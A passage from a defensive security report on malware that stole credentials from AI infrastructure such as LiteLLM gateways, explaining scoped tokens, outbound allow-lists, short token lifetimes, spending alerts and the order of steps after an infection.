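Secrets are hard to hide from malware on the machine that uses them. Build services often mask secrets in their logs, but ITPro reports that the March malware read the original values from the computer's memory. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes attackers who extracted the master key from a running LiteLLM gateway. Encrypting a key on the disk doesn't help in such cases, because the program has to decrypt it before use.

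A team can instead limit what each secret gives access to. The engineer who tests a cleaning script on 20,000 letters needs to read only those letters. If her storage token is restricted to the folder that holds them, an infostealer on her laptop can't use it to reach the other 3.98 million. A restricted token for LiteLLM's agent platform would also have stopped the October attacker from switching off the release rules.

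Narrow permissions won't protect data that the program needs. The training server has to read all the training data, so malware on that server can too. Narrow permissions also take effort to maintain, because a new feature may fail until someone adds the right permission. Teams could start by narrowing the permissions of tokens on laptops and in build pipelines, since most of the malware described so far was designed to search those places.

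### Sending data out: lists of approved addresses

An outbound allow-list is a firewall rule that blocks all connections except those to approved addresses. A build machine might need to reach PyPI, GitHub and one storage bucket. The October LiteLLM malware sent its data to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, and the agent-framework malware sent its data to a public service for testing web requests. A strict list would have blocked both uploads unless it included that testing service.

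Blocking known malicious addresses is a much weaker defence than an allow-list, which permits connections only to approved addresses. The Tensorlake malware could look up its current server in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, so the attackers could change servers without publishing a new version. An allow-list would still have blocked the new server.

The firewall also has to control DNS, which PyTorch's false dependency used to send out stolen data. eSecurity Planet recommends restricting unnecessary DNS and web connections and setting alerts for unusual ones.

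Malware can also send stolen data to an address that the team has to allow. SOCRadar advises victims of the March attack to search GitHub for repository names that TeamPCP used, which suggests that some stolen data may have gone there. A build machine that fetches its code from GitHub can't block the whole site. The team could allow downloads but block uploads, although this requires a firewall that checks more than the address.

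Allow-lists are more practical for servers than for engineers' laptops. A training server may contact only a dozen services, which the team can list in an afternoon, while a laptop contacts hundreds of websites and often leaves the office network. Research machines are in between, because each new dataset or model may come from a new address, and researchers will dislike the list if it blocks one and an overnight job fails.

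### Using what was stolen: how long a token lasts

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. In the October attack on LiteLLM, for example, if a build machine had installed version 1.107.0 at the last possible moment and the malware had immediately copied a new one-hour token, the thief would have had at most an hour to use it.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Time since upload | What happens |
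|---|---|---|
| 11:39 | 0 | The malicious version appears on PyPI |
| 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes | The machine installs it and loses a new token |
| 14:23 | 2 hours 44 minutes | The token expires |
| About 16:10 | About 4 hours 30 minutes | The attacker starts testing stolen AWS credentials |

A one-hour token stolen through PyPI would have expired well over an hour and a half before the first test that Wiz observed. The malicious Docker images stayed available until 14:20, but a one-hour token stolen then would also have expired before the test. A 12-hour token would still have worked. For a machine infected through PyPI at the last moment, the longest token lifetime that would have been safe was about 2 hours 45 minutes.

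The sources disagree on when the four and a half hours began. Martin counts them from the upload, as in the table, while Help Net Security counts them from when the data left the victims' systems. If Help Net Security is right, the attacker was slower, so the token would have expired even longer before the test.

A one-hour limit on credentials works only against a slow thief. ITmedia reports that the October malware could check whether stolen AWS credentials worked, so the tests that Wiz saw may not have been the first. The March malware immediately used AWS keys to request more secrets. In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub, and SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that people tried to use it "within minutes". Heavy use didn't begin until about 40 days later, when intruders sent more than 75,000 prompts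 in two days. A one-hour limit would have prevented the heavy use but perhaps not the early attempts.

Malware on a live machine may also be able to get a new token whenever the old one expires, as the agent-framework malware tried to do. The October LiteLLM stealer normally collected data only once from each machine, but its backdoor could have downloaded code to request more tokens. Help Net Security reports that the file the backdoor would have used to find that code was empty when the security firm Socket checked it on 21 October.

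Short token lifetimes make more work for operators. Programs have to renew their tokens automatically, and a fault in the renewal service can stop every job. Some AI providers' keys work until the owner revokes them, so a gateway that stores such keys remains a good target.

#### Spending limits and alerts

If a thief does get a working key, a spending limit can reduce the bill. A limit would have helped METR, had one been available, but not Cursor or Notion, which lost data.

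In 2024 Sysdig found intruders checking the quotas on stolen credentials, which limit how much a customer can use a model. Brucato warned in The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) that attackers who use up the quota can also stop the victim from using the models. This is another reason to give each key its own limit.

Alerts work better if they go off before the spending starts. The October attacker checked which of Amazon's AI models each stolen account could use. An account that normally calls only one model is unlikely to need a list of them, so that request would be worth an alert, especially if it comes from an unfamiliar address. eSecurity Planet recommends watching for such requests. The intruders that Sysdig observed also looked at the accounts' logging settings, probably to avoid leaving records, so teams should not give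 ordinary keys access to those settings.

Someone still has to act on the alert. AWS told Permiso about its leaked key on the day the file went online, and the researchers left the key active to watch the thieves. A busy company might miss the same message by accident, and false alarms, such as those set off by an engineer trying a new model, make this more likely.

### What to do after an infection

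Uninstalling a poisoned package doesn't cancel the keys it has stolen, and if the package used a startup hook, the usual uninstall command runs the malware again. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM warned that a machine may have been infected even if a search finds none of the malicious files.

The response should normally follow this order:

1. Isolate the machine from the network before anyone starts Python or pip on it, as StepSecurity advised after the agent-framework attack. This stops further uploads and requests for new tokens. Nobody should log in to anything from the machine, because HiddenLayer warns that an infostealer can take those credentials too.
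2. Revoke its credentials from a clean machine. This includes every secret the infected machine could reach, whether or not it appears on a published list of the malware's targets. For an AI gateway, it means the keys for every provider, since NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that a gateway handles them all.
3. Cancel login sessions and deal with identity tokens. Changing a password may leave a stolen browser session active. Identity tokens that a cloud service has already issued also stay valid, so the team may have to remove the machine's permissions until they expire, and check which outside pipelines its cloud account trusts.
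4. Rebuild the machine from a clean image. HiddenLayer recommends this over trying to remove the malware, because attackers may have installed something that nobody has found yet.
5. Check the storage and account logs for copied data, new users and new keys.

Issuing a new key doesn't always revoke the old one, so the service may still accept it. Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026) describes a large American technology company that told the researcher Kevin Beaumont it had long since replaced all its secrets from the March attack. He checked and found that nearly all the old ones still worked. A team can catch this by trying each old key from a clean machine and confirming that the service rejects it.

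#### Malware that reacts when a token is revoked

Some malware may destroy files if the victim revokes a token too early. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Tensorlake malware monitored stolen GitHub tokens and, under certain conditions, could run code designed to wipe the user's home folder if it detected that a token had stopped working. Researchers have seen similar functions in earlier versions of the same worm. The article doesn't report that anyone lost files in the Tensorlake attack.

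Mishcon de Reya therefore advises victims to remove the parts of the malware that keep running before they revoke any tokens. But a long investigation would give the thief more time, and the October attacker was testing credentials within hours. Switching the machine off is probably the quickest solution, because the malware can't delete anything while it isn't running. The team can then revoke the tokens from another computer straight away and examine the disk later. Disconnecting the machine from the network may not be enough, because the malware might treat a lost connection as a revoked token.

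Switching off an infected machine destroys any evidence held only in its memory, so investigators may object. A disposable build machine usually holds nothing worth saving, so the team can delete it. If several infected machines share a token, the team has to switch them all off before revoking it. A recent backup on a separate system makes the threat much less serious.

#### Looking for copied data

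The log search should start from the earliest date a theft could have happened. SOCRadar says that analysis published in August overturned the original timeline of the March attack by showing that exposure began before the poisoned LiteLLM packages appeared on PyPI. A company that also used the Trivy scanner should therefore search from 19 March or earlier, since TeamPCP redirected Trivy's tags that day.

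A complete copy of the team's 4 million letters, at about three kilobytes each, would be roughly 12 gigabytes. If the storage log shows that much data going to an unfamiliar address between the infection and the revocation, someone has almost certainly copied the collection. A download through the infected training server would be harder to spot, but if the log covers individual files, the team could compare the download times with its record of training jobs.
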